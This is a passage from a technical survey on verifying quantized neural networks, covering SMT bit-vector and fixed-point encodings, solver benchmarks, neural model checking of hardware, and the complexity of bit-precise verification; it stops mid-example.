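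Attack studies typically measure how often inputs that fool one network also fool the other. Even a perfect transfer rate would not show that a robustness proof still holds after quantization, because the proof covers every input in a region and a single new counterexample there invalidates it for the quantized network.

Attacks made on the quantized network and tried on the original are the most relevant here, because a missed attack is an input that fools only the quantized network. The transfer efficiency of 0.997 in that direction is reassuring, but those attacks were not designed to find differences between the networks. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that raises the quantized network's error while keeping the original's low. On three ImageNet architectures, it found inputs that fooled the 8-bit network but not the original in 92.3%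 to 97% of cases, although ordinary PGD attacks on the quantized network usually fooled both.

The experiment shows that even when the rate of ordinary transfer is high, there can be many inputs on which only the quantized network fails. It doesn't show that more than nine in ten robustness proofs would fail, because the networks had no proofs of robustness, and the original network could have been vulnerable to other changes to the same images.

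Quantization can also change a network's decisions on inputs that have not been altered by an attacker. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted public models with four widely used tools and compared their decisions on 7,854 images. The four 8-bit conversions of image models that kept accuracy within one percentage point of the original still changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the decisions. One conversion of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. Two conversions by the same tool, using different sample images to set the scales, disagreed with each other on 3.4% of the inputs.

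In a typical change, the original model labelled a photograph a golden retriever with a probability of 0.14, against 0.12 for a cocker spaniel, and the converted model labelled it a cocker spaniel. For the conversions that kept accuracy, most of the changed inputs had a similar near-tie between the top two classes. Inputs that already have a robustness proof are less likely to be so close to a tie, so these percentages don't directly predict how often proofs fail.

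Quantizing to eight bits can also reduce accuracy. Rane found that every 8-bit conversion of two compact architectures, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy. Each conversion used the tool's documented settings.

For ordinary use, an 8-bit network that keeps its accuracy is probably about as vulnerable as the original, so test results for one are good evidence about the other. That isn't enough for a formal guarantee. In the small MNIST experiment, which is still the most direct evidence on proofs, about 3% of the real-valued robustness results failed at 8 bits. More accurate rounding and better scales may reduce that share, but they don't make it zero. Lechner and colleagues therefore certify the quantized network itself.

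### The margin that would carry a proof over

A proof can carry over to the quantized network if the original network satisfies its property by a large enough margin. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) states such a condition for recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision from a model. The advice survives quantization if the original model scores the new decision above the alternatives by a large enough margin relative to the largest change that quantization causes in any class's score.

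The same reasoning works for a robustness region $R$. Let $f_j$ be the score of class $j$ in the original network and $\hat f_j$ its score in the quantized one. Suppose that no score changes by more than $\Delta$ anywhere in the region. In the worst case, the correct class $c$ loses $\Delta$ and a rival gains $\Delta$. The quantized network is therefore robust if

$$f_c(x)-\max_{j\ne c}f_j(x)\;>\;2\Delta\qquad\text{for every }x\in R .$$

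An ordinary robustness proof only shows that $f_c(x)-f_j(x)$ is positive. A verifier for real-valued networks could prove that this difference exceeds $2\Delta$ by searching for an input with $f_j(x)\ge f_c(x)-2\Delta$ instead of $f_j(x)\ge f_c(x)$. If no such input exists, the quantized network is robust as well.

In the tiny network, the smallest real-valued margin around $a=3/2$ is $3-5/2=1/2$. With three fractional bits, $\Delta$ is 0, so the proof carries over. With two bits, $\Delta$ is 1 and the condition correctly fails, since that network is not robust. With one bit, $\Delta$ is again 1 and the condition fails even though the network is robust, because the error favours the correct class and $\Delta$ bounds only the error's size. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and with a loose bound on $\Delta$ it would fail for many images whose proofs survive quantization.

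Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, had computed margins of this kind for very small classifiers. They used an SMT solver for real arithmetic to find how far from the decision boundary an input must be to keep its class when every weight and bias shifts by at most a given amount. One classifier estimated the probability that a cat was male from its height and weight. For shifts of up to 0.01, a cat classified as male needed a probability about 0.05 above the cutoff of 0.5 to keep its class. For a network with three hidden neurons that classified athletes, the required distance was up to 0.165 with rectifiers and up to 0.44 without them. A distance of 0.44 would leave almost no input with a guarantee, since a probability can't be more than 0.5 from the cutoff. The bounds cover rounding of stored parameters but not rounding of activations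 while the network runs.

Margins are useful for testing even when $\Delta$ is unknown. Rane picked the 200 training images on which the original model was closest to a tie and compared only those decisions before and after conversion. At least one of them changed in each of the 40 converted image models that changed 0.5% or more of the decisions on the full set. None changed in the 27 conversions that changed no decisions on the full set. But when quantization damaged a network badly, many confident decisions changed too, so whether a margin is safe depends on the size of the error.

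A proof requires a bound on $\Delta$ that holds throughout the region, and measuring the change on sample images gives only a lower estimate. Finding a true bound means reasoning about both networks at once.

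## Bit-vector and fixed-point encodings of integer networks, from 2020

The direct way to get a guarantee for a quantized network is to encode its integer arithmetic in the formula, so that the proof never relies on real numbers. Giacobbe and colleagues did this in 2020 with the SMT theory of bit-vectors, and their comparison of real-valued and quantized networks depends on this encoding. The encoding is short, but solvers take hours on the resulting formula, and most later work tries to reduce that time.

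### One layer as a bit-vector formula

Weights, biases and activations are $B$-bit integers in two's complement, where the leading bit counts negatively. In four bits, 1110 stands for −8 + 4 + 2 = −2. With $F$ fractional bits, neuron $i$ becomes

$$x''_i=\sum_j w_{ij}x_j,\qquad x'_i=b_i+\text{ashr}(x''_i,F),$$
$$x_i=\text{ite}\big(x'_i<0,\ 0,\ \text{ite}(x'_i\ge M,\ M,\ x'_i)\big).$$

The arithmetic right shift, ashr, drops the lowest $F$ bits and fills the vacated high bits with copies of the sign bit. The expression $\text{ite}(c,a,b)$ means "if $c$ then $a$, else $b$", and $M$ is the activation function's upper limit. The full query combines these equations for every neuron with the conditions on the inputs and outputs.

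Each bit-vector has a fixed width, so the encoding must specify how wide the sum $x''_i$ is. The product of two $B$-bit numbers needs up to $2B$ bits, and adding $k$ products needs up to $\log_2 k$ more, so a width of $2B+\lceil\log_2k\rceil$ rules out overflow. With 4-bit values and two inputs, this gives 9 bits. Eight bits can overflow, because $(-8)(-8)+(-8)(-8)=128$ is one more than the largest signed 8-bit number. The sum would wrap around to −128, which the clamp would turn into 0. An 8-bit layer with 784 inputs needs 26 bits.

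The following example applies the formula to the earlier neuron, which has weights 3 and −2, inputs 5 and 2, two fractional bits, a bias of 1, and a cap of 7.

| Step | Integer | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 · 5 | 15 | 0 0000 1111 |
| −2 · 2 | −4 | 1 1111 1100 |
| Sum | 11 | 0 0000 1011 |
| Shift right by 2 | 2 | 0 0000 0010 |
| Add the bias | 3 | 0 0000 0011 |
| Clamp | 3 | 0 0000 0011 |

The output 3 represents 0.75, as before.

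For negative sums, the shift can differ from rounding towards zero, which is how the paper's text describes the operation. With inputs 1 and 4, the sum is −5. The shift gives −2, while rounding towards zero would give −1. If the bias were 3, the neuron would output 1 under the shift and 2 under rounding towards zero. The formula is therefore exact for a device that shifts, but not for one that truncates towards zero.

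A bit-vector solver usually translates the network's arithmetic into clauses. To add two numbers, it needs a sum bit and a carry bit at each position. The sum bit is the XOR of three bits, which takes eight clauses, and the carry bit is their majority, which takes six. One 26-bit addition takes about 360 clauses, so the 783 additions of a neuron with 784 inputs take about 285,000, not counting the multiplications. The encoder can leave out inputs whose weight is zero, which helps most at low precision because more weights round to zero. With two fractional bits, every weight smaller than 1/8 in absolute value rounds to zero.

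### Balanced sums

A chip usually computes a weighted sum with a single accumulator, adding one product after another. Translating this literally gives a long chain:

$$\big(\big((p_1+p_2)+p_3\big)+p_4\big)+\dots$$

Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half, then split each half again, and so on:

$$\big((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)\big)+\big((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8)\big).$$

Adding the products in a chain or in a balanced tree gives the same result because the variables are wide enough to avoid overflow. Both layouts use $k-1$ additions for $k$ inputs, so the balanced formula is not much smaller, but it is shallower. With 784 inputs, the first product passes through 783 additions in the chain and at most 10 in the balanced tree.

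Giacobbe and colleagues report that balancing helps but don't explain why. A likely reason is that the solver can learn more useful facts about small partial sums. The average partial sum covers about 390 products in the chain, so a fact about it depends on hundreds of inputs, compared with about 10 products in the tree. A change to one input also affects far fewer intermediate values in the tree.

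They measured the effect on the MNIST network with 890 neurons, allowing 16 hours per query. The table gives median times.

| Solver and layout | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolector, chain | 3 h 25 min | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Boolector, balanced | 18 min | 1 h 29 min | 3 h 41 min | 5 h 34 min | 8 h 58 min |
| Z3, either layout | timeout | – | – | – | – |
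| Yices2, either layout | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| CVC4, either layout | out of memory | – | – | – | – |

Balancing made Boolector about 11 times faster at 6 bits and made the higher precisions feasible. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the time as roughly doubling with each extra bit. That is about right on average, but the increase ranged from almost fivefold between 6 and 7 bits to about 1.6-fold between 9 and 10. The other solvers failed on the 6-bit network, so they were not tried on the higher-precision ones. CVC4 may have failed partly because 14 queries shared a machine with 64 GB of memory.

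The method reached its limit on a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and 98.56% accuracy. At 6 bits, Boolector proved the network robust on 99% of the tested images, with a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes. At 7 bits and above, every query timed out.

These times are for one image and a change of one or two grey levels, so checking a whole test set would take months. MiniSatCS solved queries about binarized networks in milliseconds, although Jia and Rinard had trained those networks to be easy to verify.

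### Using intervals to simplify the formula

Henzinger and colleagues made the formula easier to solve by first calculating, for each neuron, an interval that contains every value it can take. Simplifications based on these intervals therefore keep the formula exact. Lechner and colleagues later built the same interval computation into training.

The most useful simplification removes branches of the clamp that can never be taken. For a 4-bit activation, which ranges from 0 to 15, the possibilities are:

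| Range before the clamp | What remains of the clamp |
|---|---|
| −9 to −2 | 0 |
| 18 to 30 | 15 |
| 2 to 11 | $x$ |
| −3 to 9 | $\max(0,x)$ |
| 4 to 20 | $\min(15,x)$ |
| −3 to 20 | $\max(0,\min(15,x))$ |

In the first three cases, the solver no longer has to consider different cases for this neuron.

The intervals also show how many bits each variable needs. If a value lies between $lb$ and $ub$, then

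$$1+\log_2\big(\max(|lb|,|ub|)+1\big)$$

bits are enough, rounded up. Suppose a sum of two products of 4-bit numbers can only lie between 11 and 21. It then needs 6 bits, whereas the general bound in their paper, which includes an extra bit for safety, gives 10.

The last technique reuses multiplications. Many neurons in the next layer take the same activation $x$ as input, each with its own weight. Once $3x$ has been computed, shifting it left by one bit gives $6x$, and negating it gives $-3x$. Apart from its sign and a shift, every nonzero 6-bit weight is one of the 16 odd numbers from 1 to 31, so no activation needs more than 16 different products, however many neurons use it. Cheng and colleagues had similarly shared additions between binarized neurons, but that works less well with more bits, because two neurons then rarely have several weights in common.

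The test network had layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons and was trained with quantization-aware training at 6 bits. The baseline was the balanced encoding in Boolector, with either Lingeling or CaDiCaL as the SAT solver. The improved version used CaDiCaL. The table gives the number of queries settled.

| Dataset | Radius | Queries | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | Improved encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
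| MNIST | 1 | 99 | 63 | 92 | 99 |
| MNIST | 2 | 99 | 0 | 20 | 94 |
| MNIST | 3 | 96 | 0 | 2 | 71 |
| MNIST | 4 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 87 | 2 | 44 | 76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 90 | 0 | 7 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 43 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

On MNIST, the improved encoding cut the median time from 2,798 seconds, for the baseline with CaDiCaL, to 5 seconds. These medians cover only settled queries, and the improved encoding settled many harder ones, so the real speedup is probably larger. Some of the progress since 2020 came from a better SAT solver. Replacing Lingeling with CaDiCaL raised the number of settled MNIST queries at radius 1 from 63 to 92 with no change to the encoding.

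Henzinger and colleagues then turned off one technique at a time on the 391 MNIST queries:

| Version | Queries settled | Total time on settled queries |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 h |
| No reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 h |
| No minimal bit widths | 315 | 5.1 h |
| No removal of clamp branches | 88 | 83.2 h |
| No interval analysis | 107 | 126.0 h |

Almost the entire gain came from simplifying the clamps. The other two techniques, reusing products and trimming widths, may even have done harm on their own. With only those two active, the solver settled 88 queries, compared with 115 with the baseline encoding and the same SAT solver. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that this is because Boolector tries a fast local search for a solution before translating the formula into clauses. The two techniques simplify the clauses, but they also link variables that were previously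 separate, which could hinder the local search.

The importance of the clamps also helps explain the decline at larger radii. When pixels can change more, the intervals widen and rule out fewer branches. Narodytska and colleagues had used the same effect in binarized networks by training neurons to keep a constant output.

Henzinger and colleagues concluded that further progress would require connecting the encoding more closely with the solver, instead of giving the solver one large formula. They also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is written in a bit-vector logic. Integer programming is an exact alternative to bit-vectors.

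### A theory of fixed-point arithmetic

In a bit-vector formula, the rounding rule is implicit in the shifts and easy to get wrong. *An SMT Theory of Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (Baranowski, He and colleagues, 2020) proposed making fixed-point numbers a type that solvers support. Each existing tool for fixed-point programs had its own version of the arithmetic, which made the tools difficult to compare and their code difficult to reuse.

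A type in this theory specifies the total number of bits, the number of fractional bits, and whether the numbers are signed. Multiplication and division take a rounding mode, up or down, and all arithmetic operations take an overflow mode. *Saturation* replaces an out-of-range result with the nearest representable number, while *wrap-around* keeps only the lowest bits, as ordinary processor arithmetic does.

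The theory defines each operation by computing the exact rational result, rounding it, and then handling overflow. The order of the last two steps can change the result. For example, an unsigned number with three bits, two of them fractional, ranges from 0 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25. Suppose the exact result is 1.875, rounding is upward, and overflow wraps around. Rounding first gives 2, which wraps around to 0. Handling overflow first leaves 1.875 unchanged, because it is below 2, and rounding then gives 2, which is out of range.

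The overflow mode also determines whether the balanced layout is valid for a device with a narrow accumulator. Wrap-around addition gives the same result in any order, but saturating addition does not. With 4-bit signed integers, adding 7, 1 and −1 from left to right gives 6 under saturation, because 7 + 1 stays at 7. Adding 1 and −1 first, then adding 7, gives 7.

Multiplication in the theory returns a number of the same type as its operands, so it rounds every product. Many devices round only after adding all the products, which can give a different answer. With two fractional bits and rounding down, $0.75\cdot0.25+0.75\cdot0.25$ is 0 if each product is rounded, because each is 0.1875. If the device rounds the total of 0.375 instead, the answer is 0.25. The theory can also describe devices that round the total, but the formula has to convert the operands to a wider type first.

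Baranowski and colleagues implemented two ways of solving such formulas, by translating them into bit-vectors or into real arithmetic. They tested both on 218 problems adapted from a solver competition, each with four combinations of rounding and overflow modes. The bit-vector version generally timed out or crashed less often. Its advantage was clearest with wrap-around, which takes almost no work in bit-vectors because the solver drops the upper bits, but requires a remainder operation in real arithmetic. Some saturation problems were easier with reals. The solvers never gave conflicting results about whether a formula was satisfiable, which is some evidence that the two translations are correct.

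Baranowski and colleagues also used the theory to verify quantized networks. Henzinger and colleagues note that these networks were small because the solvers were prototypes. So far, the theory has mainly contributed a precise way to state which arithmetic a proof covers.

### Checking the network's source code

A deployed network is also a program. *Software model checking* tests whether any execution of a program can violate a stated condition, and Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, applied it to networks written in C. Song, Manino and colleagues (2021), in *QNNVerifier*, released the method as an open-source tool. It works in five steps:

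1. Convert the network from a standard format, such as ONNX or Keras, into C code.
2. State the property in the code. An `assume` instruction restricts the inputs, for example to `x1 >= 0 && x1 <= 2`, and an `assert` instruction gives the required output, for example `y2 > y1`.
3. Run the code analyser Frama-C to find a range for each neuron, and add the ranges to the code as further `assume` instructions.
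4. Replace the arithmetic with fixed-point operations of the chosen precision, and replace smooth activation functions with lookup tables.
5. Run the model checker ESBMC, which translates the program into an SMT formula and calls a solver.

The generated code rounds each product before adding it, so the tool verifies a different device from the one Giacobbe and colleagues describe. All layers must also use the same precision.

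The tool uses lookup tables for functions such as the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, which a bit-vector formula cannot express directly. If the slope never exceeds $\lambda$ on an interval of length $L$, then $1+L\lambda/\varepsilon$ evenly spaced entries keep the error within $\varepsilon$. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so covering the range from −20 to 20 with an error of at most 0.01 takes 1,001 entries.

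The proof then covers a network that uses the table, so it may not hold for a device that computes the function differently. Sena and colleagues compared tables with different spacings on 156 queries about two small networks. Moving from one decimal place to two changed one answer from unsafe to safe. With three decimal places, 66 queries timed out, including every query for which a coarser table had led to a counterexample.

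The two networks were very small. One classifies irises from four measurements using seven hidden neurons, and the other recognizes vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images using 14 hidden neurons. Yices was the fastest solver, in some cases 100 times faster than Boolector, while Z3 failed to finish most queries. Giacobbe and colleagues had found only Boolector usable, so the ranking evidently depends on the network and the encoding. Sena and colleagues suspect that Yices does well because ESBMC's formulas also contain arrays and uninterpreted functions, which Yices handles particularly efficiently.

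Writing the sums in the C code as a chain or as a balanced tree made almost no difference, because ESBMC balances them itself. Without its simplifications, which include this balancing, every query exhausted 128 GB of memory before finishing. The ranges from Frama-C made some queries up to 100 times faster, but only when the property held. This is probably because narrower ranges reduce the space that a proof has to cover, while the solver may find a counterexample without exploring much of that space.

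Solving time tended to rise with word length up to about 15 bits, and then the trend almost disappeared. The answers varied most at low precision. One property of the iris network held at 6 bits, failed at 7, held at 8, failed from 9 to 11, and held from 12 bits onwards. Giacobbe and colleagues had predicted this irregular pattern with their tiny network.

Sena and colleagues compared their method with verifiers for real-valued networks on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that give collision-avoidance advice to unmanned aircraft. On one property, their method verified all 45 networks, while the SMT-based verifier Marabou timed out on 13. Their method was also faster than a single-threaded version of the interval-based verifier Neurify on 24 of the 45, although Neurify's normal parallel version was usually faster than theirs.

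This evidence is weaker than it looks. The fixed-point version used 32-bit numbers with only four fractional bits, so every weight was rounded to a multiple of 1/16. The rounded network could behave quite differently from the original and be easier to verify. The comparison also covers only one property, chosen because the other tools timed out on it least often.

### Quantized networks as proofs about chips

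Most of this work verifies the network itself. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) instead used a quantized network as the proof that a chip design is correct.

Their example is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties completely, and starts again. The designer wants to know that the buffer will keep becoming full for as long as the chip runs. One way to prove this is to find a *ranking function*, which assigns a number to each state of the chip. While the buffer is not full, this number must fall at every clock cycle. Since it cannot fall forever, the buffer must eventually be full. In the example, the function equals 14 just after the buffer starts to empty and counts down to 1 when the buffer is full again.

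The method trains a small network to be such a ranking function. It first simulates random runs of the chip together with an automaton that tracks possible violations of the specification. A run violates the specification if it visits certain states of the automaton, called fair states, infinitely often. The ranking value must therefore drop whenever the system leaves a fair state, and it must never rise. The training loss is zero when every step in the simulated runs meets both conditions.

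To cover all other steps, the method quantizes the network and asks a bit-vector solver whether the chip and automaton can make a step for which

$$V(r,q)-\mathbf 1_F(q)<V(r',q') .$$

Here, $r$ and $q$ are the states of the chip's registers and of the automaton before the step, and $r'$ and $q'$ are the states after it. The term $\mathbf 1_F(q)$ is 1 if $q$ is fair and 0 otherwise. If such a step exists, it goes into the training data, and training starts again. If none exists, the quantized network is a valid proof. The proof uses only the quantized network, so the original doesn't need to have the same property. The chip also computes with bit-vectors, so the solver can handle the chip and the network in the same theory.

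The encoding uses the layer formula from 2020, with two changes for the solver Bitwuzla. Negative numbers slowed Bitwuzla down considerably, so the encoding adds the products with positive and negative weights separately and subtracts once at the end. The earlier sum $3\cdot5-2\cdot2$ becomes 15 minus 4, with no negative factor. The encoding also replaces each multiplication with shifts and additions, so that $6x$ becomes $4x+2x$.

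Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, with a time limit of five hours per task. The default network had two hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons.

| Tool | Tasks completed, out of 194 |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv | 117 |
| ABC | 57 |

The method failed on all ten tasks for a display controller because training got stuck before the loss reached zero. On a simple transmitter design, it took up to half an hour, while the three other tools in the table needed seconds. The choice of designs probably helps the method, since many are built around counters, for which a countdown is a natural proof. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other hardware.

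The solver was again the bottleneck. Training usually took less than five minutes and was faster than the final check on 97% of the tasks. The method completed 93% of the tasks with the default network size, 74% with larger hidden layers of 15 and 8 neurons, and 63% with layers of 5 and 3. Even a network with 13 hidden neurons can take hours to check, partly because the query covers every possible state of the chip instead of a small region around one input.

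## How hard bit-precise verification is in theory, 2021 to 2026

Verifiers for quantized networks have always handled much smaller networks than verifiers for real-valued ones, either because the tools are less mature or because the problem is harder. In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues published a theorem that supports the view that the problem is harder, in the same paper as their faster encoding. In 2026, another group argued that many readers had misunderstood the theorem.

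The results use three classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that is short (polynomial in the size of the question) and quick to check. It is in PSPACE if a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. Each class contains the one before it. Most researchers expect all three to differ, but so far only NP and NEXPTIME have been proved to differ. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

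The problem is to decide whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output. If one does, the network fails, and that input is the natural certificate. If none does, the network is safe, but no known kind of certificate for safety is always short. Most researchers believe that no such kind exists, which would mean that some robust networks have only very long proofs of robustness, whatever the proof format.

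### Real-valued networks

It is NP-complete to decide whether a network with rectifiers (ReLUs) and exact arithmetic can violate a specification made of linear inequalities. The 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex stated this, but its proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proofs of both NP membership and NP-hardness.

The original proof that the problem is in NP relied on guessing a violating input and running the network on it. But a real number can have infinitely many digits, and the proof didn't show that a violating input with a short representation must exist whenever there is a violating input at all. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which records whether each ReLU passes its input on or outputs 0. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a violating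 input with that pattern or rule one out in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has a short one, which gives the missing bound on the input's length. Trying every pattern also takes polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. For example, a network with 10 ReLUs has 1,024 patterns to try.

For hardness, they build a network from a Boolean formula with three literals per clause. With inputs of 0 and 1, negation is $1-x$, and a clause is

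$$\text{or}(x_1,x_2,x_3)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2-x_3).$$

Adding up the clauses gives the number that are true. The network also has to reject inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The 2017 proof used a component that was supposed to do this for a small $\varepsilon$, but it also accepts $x=2\varepsilon$. The corrected component is

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\tfrac12-x\big)+\text{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big)-\tfrac12,$$

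which is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

### Truth tables packed into wide numbers

Henzinger and colleagues study networks of fixed-point integers with specifications in a bit-vector logic. The logic allows equality and the bitwise operations AND, OR and NOT, which act on each bit position separately. They prove that finding a violation is PSPACE-hard, by translating quantified Boolean formulas into networks. In such a formula, every variable comes with "for all" or "there exists", as in

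$$\forall p\ \exists q:\ (p\vee q)\wedge(\neg p\vee\neg q).$$

This formula is true because $q$ can always be the opposite of $p$. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

The value of $q$ may depend on $p$, so showing that the formula is true requires a truth table for $q$. With $k$ "for all" variables, a table can have $2^k$ rows. The reduction stores each table in a single $2^k$-bit number, with one bit per row. A bitwise operation then evaluates all the rows at once, and the formula is true if some choice of tables makes the result 1 in every row.

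In the example, $k=1$, so the numbers have two bits:

| | Row $p=0$ | Row $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p$, a constant | 0 | 1 |
| $q$, chosen by the solver | 1 | 0 |
| $p\vee q$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\neg p\vee\neg q$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both clauses | 1 | 1 |

The solver's task is to find the input 10, which is the truth table of "not $p$".

Swapping the quantifiers gives $\exists q\ \forall p$. Now $q$ can't depend on $p$, so its table has one entry, which the network copies into both rows. The solver can therefore choose only 00 or 11, which give 01 and 10. Neither result is 11, so no violation exists, which is correct because the swapped formula is false.

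The network builds the constants and makes the copies. Writing out a constant of $2^k$ bits in the specification would take exponential space, so the network takes an extra input that the specification forces to be all ones, by requiring that its leading bit is 1 and that every 1 is followed by another. Shifting 11 right by one place gives 01, shifting it by two gives 00, and the difference is 01, the constant for $p$. (The paper's general formula for the second shift is $2^{2u}$ places, where $u$ is the number of earlier "for all" variables. This gives one place here instead of two, so the formula should evidently be $2^{u+1}$.) For wider numbers, the network repeatedly shifts the pattern and adds the result to the original, so 01000000 becomes 01010000 and then 01010101. Each step doubles the number of copies, so a short network is enough even for very wide numbers.

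The proof depends on writing the bit width in binary. With 30 "for all" variables, each number is $2^{30}$ (about a billion) bits wide, but that width takes only 31 binary digits to write. If the size of the question were measured by the width itself, the translated question would be exponentially larger than the formula, and the proof would fail. An 8-bit number has room for only eight rows, or three "for all" variables. The theorem therefore has little bearing on the networks people deploy, whose bit width stays fixed while the number of neurons grows.

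Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra hardness to the network, because satisfiability for the specification logic alone is only NP-complete. They acknowledge that the logic is richer than the linear inequalities most users need.

### The classification of 2026

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) instead attributes the jump to the specification language. It distinguishes two cases. In the first, the network is already stored in the arithmetic that runs it, so every weight takes up the full width. In the second, the network has rational weights and comes with an instruction such as "run this at 16 bits", so the width is a separate input written in binary.

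| Setting | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational arithmetic | NP-complete | – |
| Network stored in its own arithmetic | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Width given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, floating-point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

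The second row covers the usual case of a finished network on a known device. The certificate here is the violating input. The stored weights are as wide as the input values, so this input is short compared with the network, and running the network once checks it. The hardness proof from Boolean formulas also applies, because it needs only the constants 0, ½ and 1 and enough bits to count the clauses.

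### Reading the numbers one bit at a time

If the bit width is given separately in binary, a violating input can be exponentially long, so a program with polynomial memory can't store it. Alsmann and colleagues avoid storing it by checking the input and output one bit position at a time, starting with the lowest.

Multiplication by 3 shows how this works. At each position, the checker computes three times the input bit plus the carry, outputs the last binary digit, and carries the rest. For the input 5, which is 101 in binary:

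| Position | Input bit | Carry in | 3 × bit + carry | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1111, or 15. The carry never exceeds 2, even if the number has a billion bits.

For a whole network, the checker is a finite automaton whose state contains the current position, a carry for every weighted sum, a guessed activation pattern, and the information needed to check the rounding. There are exponentially many states, but each has a short description. A second automaton checks the specification and tracks only whether the two sides of each equality have matched so far. A program can then guess the violating input bit by bit while storing only the current pair of states, so the problem is in PSPACE.

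Floating-point addition doesn't fit this scheme. Before a device adds two floating-point numbers, it shifts the one with the smaller exponent to line up their digits. The automaton would have to store all the digits in between, and there can be exponentially many. If the exponent width is fixed, as it is when moving between fp32 and bf16, the shift is bounded and the argument works. Whether the general case is NEXPTIME-hard is an open question.

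### What causes the jump to PSPACE

The table partly supports Alsmann and colleagues. With a separate binary width, replacing bit-vector specifications with linear ones lowers the complexity from PSPACE to NP. But keeping the bit-vector specifications and storing the network at full width also lowers it to NP, as does removing the network, since the specification logic alone is NP-complete. The higher complexity requires the separate binary width, the bit-vector specifications and the network together, so naming any one of them as the cause is misleading.

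An older result explains what the network contributes. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere (2013), in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics*, classify bit-vector formulas whose widths are in binary:

| Operations allowed | Deciding whether the formula can be true |
|---|---|
| Bitwise operations and equality | NP-complete |
| The same, plus shifts by one place | PSPACE-complete |
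| The same, plus shifts by any constant | NEXPTIME-complete |

Without shifts, the bit positions don't interact. One position where two words differ is enough to show that they are unequal, so we can keep one such position for each inequality and delete the others. This shrinks billion-bit words to at most the length of the formula. A shift links neighbouring positions, so we can no longer delete them freely.

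In the model of Henzinger and colleagues, each neuron can perform such shifts by its own amount, written in binary. A one-layer network can therefore perform all the shifts in a formula from the last row, and the specification can express the rest of the formula. Since they note that their version of the problem lies in NEXPTIME, this suggests that it is NEXPTIME-complete and not just PSPACE-hard.

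Alsmann and colleagues get a PSPACE upper bound because their networks can shift only through their weights. A shift by $c$ places needs the weight $2^{-c}$, which takes about $c$ digits to write, so very long shifts need very long weights. The lower bound they cite comes from a reduction by Henzinger and colleagues that uses exponentially long shifts, so it doesn't transfer directly. The PSPACE-hardness result of Fröhlich and colleagues probably does transfer, because it needs only shifts by one place, which a weight of ½ with rounding down provides.

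If the inputs are graphs, verification can be PSPACE-hard even without binary-encoded widths or bit-vector specifications. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) study networks in which each node of a graph updates its values using the sum of its neighbours' values. A typical property is that a social network's bot detector flags every account that sends at least 100 messages a minute. The specifications are linear, and the width is encoded in unary, which they justify by noting that a computer has to store all the bits anyway. The graph that violates a specification can be exponentially large. For example, if every node has four successors, the part of the graph that affects a ten-layer network's output at one node can contain more than a million nodes.

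### The cost of arithmetic in the NP proofs

Alsmann and colleagues assume that every addition and multiplication takes constant time. Without this assumption, the check is slower but still polynomial for a network stored in its own arithmetic. Adding two $w$-bit numbers takes about $w$ steps and multiplying them takes at most about $w^2$, and the network already contains $w$-bit numbers.

The assumption matters much more when the width is a separate binary input. Even writing down a billion-bit number takes a billion steps. Alsmann and colleagues argue that a short violating input always suffices, because solvable linear programs have short solutions. But that fact concerns exact arithmetic, and rounding can create violations that exact arithmetic doesn't have. Consider the network

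$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x/2),\qquad y=\text{ReLU}(h_1-2h_2),$$

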